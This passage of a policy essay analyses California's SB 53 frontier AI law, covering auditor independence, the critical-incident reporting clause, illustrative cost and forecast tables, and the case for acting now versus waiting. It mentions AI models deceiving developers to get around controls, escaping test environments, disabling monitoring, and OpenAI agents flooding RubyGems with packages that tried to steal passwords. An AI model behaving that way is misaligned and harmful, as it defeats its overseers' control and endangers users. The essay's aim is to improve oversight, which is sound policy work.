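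An early dispute fits the first half of this account. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. This is only an allegation. The dispute also counts in the law's favour, since an outside group could compare the company's conduct with a published promise. We don't yet know whether promises will now become vaguer. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the July incident, so researchers could count the checkable commitments in the old and new versions.

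Before the bill was adopted, opponents predicted that it would impose too much burden and bring too little benefit. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said it "risks stifling frontier model development without adequately improving safety" (Route Fifty, *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, 2025). The warning about stifling development looks like a false alarm so far. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes "striking advances" in AI in the year after the law passed. We can't know how that year would have gone without SB 53, but if the law had stifled development, we should see some sign of it. The warning that it would not adequately improve safety looks more accurate after July, as does Lekas's complaint about "vague disclosure and reporting mandates".

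Supporters of a light law can reasonably reply that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, as *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues. Even a vague framework can be compared with another developer's. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical and says the law provides "merely" a "disclosure of intentions".

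Outside auditors are meant to provide the missing check. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, delayed until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Under the accord, six of the world's largest AI developers and chip companies will hire auditors in 2027.

The order of the deadlines is a problem because each company must hire its auditor by December 31, a month before its minimum standards have to be in place. Each company also sets its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company meets standards too weak to matter. California has passed laws to certify AI auditors and regulate their independence, but the registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

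Financial auditing shows what can happen when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, gave the hiring decision to independent board committees, and created a body to inspect auditors.

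These reforms did not end the problems with audits. In their 2023 inspections, American inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. This figure overstates the problem in ordinary audits, because inspectors choose some audits for being risky and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts are wrong. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits inspectors planned to review.

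Inspections still matter because they can make strict audits more profitable than lenient ones. Suppose an AI auditor earns a profit of $3 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. A critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, which costs the auditor $6 million on average. A lenient report has a 2% chance of leading to a scandal that costs $50 million, or $1 million on average, so the auditor does better to be lenient. If surprise inspections raised that chance to 20%, leniency would cost $10 million on average, and the auditor would do better to be strict.

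The best experiment on this tested audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so rechecking would work less well for AI. The accord's signatories could still copy the common fund and the random assignment, because neither depends on measurement.

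There is no evidence yet on how the accord's auditors will behave, but most of their first public statements will probably be favourable. Readers would learn very little from this unless they could also see the standards, the tests and how the company chose the auditor.

### One reporting clause through four methods

SB 53's clause on "critical safety incidents" is short enough to put through each of the methods described so far. It covers four kinds of event:

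- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if this leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if this leads to death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

According to LawAI, a developer need only report when the incident occurred, why it falls under the clause, whether the company was using the model internally, and, briefly, what happened. These reports are useful because some dangers appear only once a model is in use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that audits before release may not prevent every incident.

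An impact assessment starts with costs. The figures below, which are invented and cover ten developers, compare the clause with a broader version that requires a report whenever a model gets around a safeguard, even if no one is hurt.

| Per year | Clause as enacted | Broader clause |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1 | 400 |
| Developers' time on reports | $30,000 | $2.4 million |
| State's time on reports | $10,000 | $0.8 million |
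| Monitoring needed to notice incidents | None | $20 million |
| Total | $40,000 | $23.2 million |

Most of the extra cost comes from monitoring, which a table limited to paperwork would have left out. If early warnings could prevent incidents that cost $500 million each, the broader clause would break even by preventing one about every 22 years. The analyst assumed that developers would report 400 incidents, so the table cannot show whether they would.

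A hostile reader tests that assumption by acting as a developer's lawyer. If a foreign state steals the weights and nobody is hurt, the lawyer advises that no report is due. If a model deceives its testers, the lawyer asks the testers to record that the risk did not increase "materially". Since the clause applies only to incidents a company discovers, the lawyer may also suggest spending less on monitoring. LawAI describes most of these gaps and recommends a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. It wrote after the Hugging Face breach, but a hostile reader could have found the injury requirement in 2025 by applying the clause to a theft.

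The broader clause also needs a hostile reading. LawAI wants developers to report "a model's circumvention of its developer's controls". A cautious lawyer could apply this to every instance of a user tricking a chatbot into answering a forbidden question, which might mean thousands of reports a day. A company could also hide one alarming report among hundreds of trivial ones.

A small trial would show how often developers disagree about what the wording covers. The Office of Emergency Services could send 40 incident descriptions to eight developers and ask each, separately, which incidents it would report and how soon it would know the basic facts. Some cases could be real, such as the May 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a library of computer code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. If the developers split evenly on a case, the wording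 should be revised. The trial would not show whether companies look for incidents when nobody is testing them.

Europe already has some rough evidence of this kind. According to LawAI, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office but not the RubyGems incident. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the Act defines "serious incident" in terms that suit finished products better than models.

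Forecasters can then estimate how the two versions would perform by the end of 2028. These probabilities are invented as well.

| Outcome | Clause as enacted | Broader clause |
|---|---|---|
| The state receives at least ten reports of incidents without injury | 5% | 85% |
| An outsider exposes a serious incident that no developer had reported | 75% | 45% |
| The state receives over 5,000 reports in a year | Under 1% | 30% |

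The forecast ranks the lawyer's discoveries by importance. A 30% chance of a flood of reports is high enough to justify a separate route for minor events. The 45% in the middle row is a reminder that even a good clause depends on companies noticing what their models do. Forecasters could start from known cases, including the six in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. They could later check their forecasts against the anonymous summaries that the state must publish each year, starting by January 1, 2027. Under the enacted clause, a summary might contain no incidents, which readers could mistake for good news.

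Together, the methods suggest this rewrite:

| Part of the clause | As enacted | Rewritten | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or very large losses | A model escapes a test environment, disables monitoring or enters an outside system without permission, or someone steals its weights | Hostile reading |
| Models | Those above 10²⁶ operations | All of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those in training | Hostile reading |
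| Detection | No duty | Reasonable monitoring, including of internal models | Hostile reading, with the price from the cost table |
| Deadline | 15 days | Known facts in 72 hours, full account in 30 days | Small trial, if it shows that causes take longer to establish than basic facts |
| Minor events | No duty | One monthly count by type | Forecast of a flood of reports |

LawAI would also let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, investigate incidents and warn other developers about a shared weakness. The power to add categories would have been useful in July, when the office had to wait for the legislature. Newsom started the process of amending the law in September with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and LawAI wrote its proposals in response.

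### Act now or wait?

This kind of work takes time, and some people think there is too little left. On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced several bills on frontier AI. One of them, SB 27, would limit the computing power companies could use for AI research and delay the use of new models for that research. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) endorses it in *RTFB*. He would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement such a law badly, but he now thinks that risk has to be taken because he believes AI could begin improving itself rapidly within a year.

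Others prefer to regulate only what evidence supports. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Supporters of this approach also fear that a hasty rule will be hard to change or repeal. Companies that have paid to comply want newcomers to bear the same cost, and auditors and consultants come to depend on the rule for income.

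The disagreement depends on a few quantities, including how quickly legislators would repair a flawed rule and how likely a disaster is during the wait. Suppose a hasty rule has a 40% chance of a flaw that costs $2 billion a year, and six months of assessment would cut the chance to 20%. Waiting would then save an average of $400 million if legislators would repair the flaw in one year, and $3.2 billion if they would take eight. Suppose also that the rule would prevent a $50 billion disaster. Waiting six months would then cost an average of about $300 million if the chance of that disaster is 0.1% a month, and about $3 billion if it is 1% a month.

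| Monthly chance of disaster | Flaw repaired in 1 year | Flaw repaired in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Waiting is slightly better | Waiting is much better |
| 1% | Acting is much better | Nearly equal |

People who want to act now must assume that the danger is close and that the rule would work. If SB 27 prevented only one disaster in ten, the harm from waiting would be 90% lower than if it prevented them all. They must also assume that a bad rule could be repaired or would do less harm than the disaster. There is some evidence that rules can be repaired. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they began, and the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply.

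Those who want to wait must assume that flaws last, as they did with cookie banners, that assessment would remove many of them, and that legislators will still be able to act after companies and customers have come to depend on the technology. The second assumption is weaker than the first, because no study has measured how many side effects official assessments catch. If six months of work cut the chance of a flaw only from 40% to 35%, waiting would save at most $800 million in this example.

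Putting everything in dollars favours neither side, but it hides which losses are permanent. Legislators can repeal a law, but they cannot undo a disaster that kills thousands of people. Repeal also cannot bring back people who died because a rule delayed a useful medicine. The calculation therefore needs separate estimates of the permanent losses on each side.

When there isn't time for a six-month assessment, a shorter one is usually possible. California's constitution normally bars legislators from acting on a new bill for 30 days, which is enough time for a hostile reading and a first set of forecasts. But legislatures cannot give every bill this much attention. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law.

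It makes sense to spend the most time on rules that would be hardest to reverse. If California adopted the broader reporting clause and later repealed it, companies would be left with monitoring systems that many would want anyway. Limits on research computing are riskier in this respect because companies might move laboratories and data centres abroad, and would be unlikely to bring them back after the limits were repealed.
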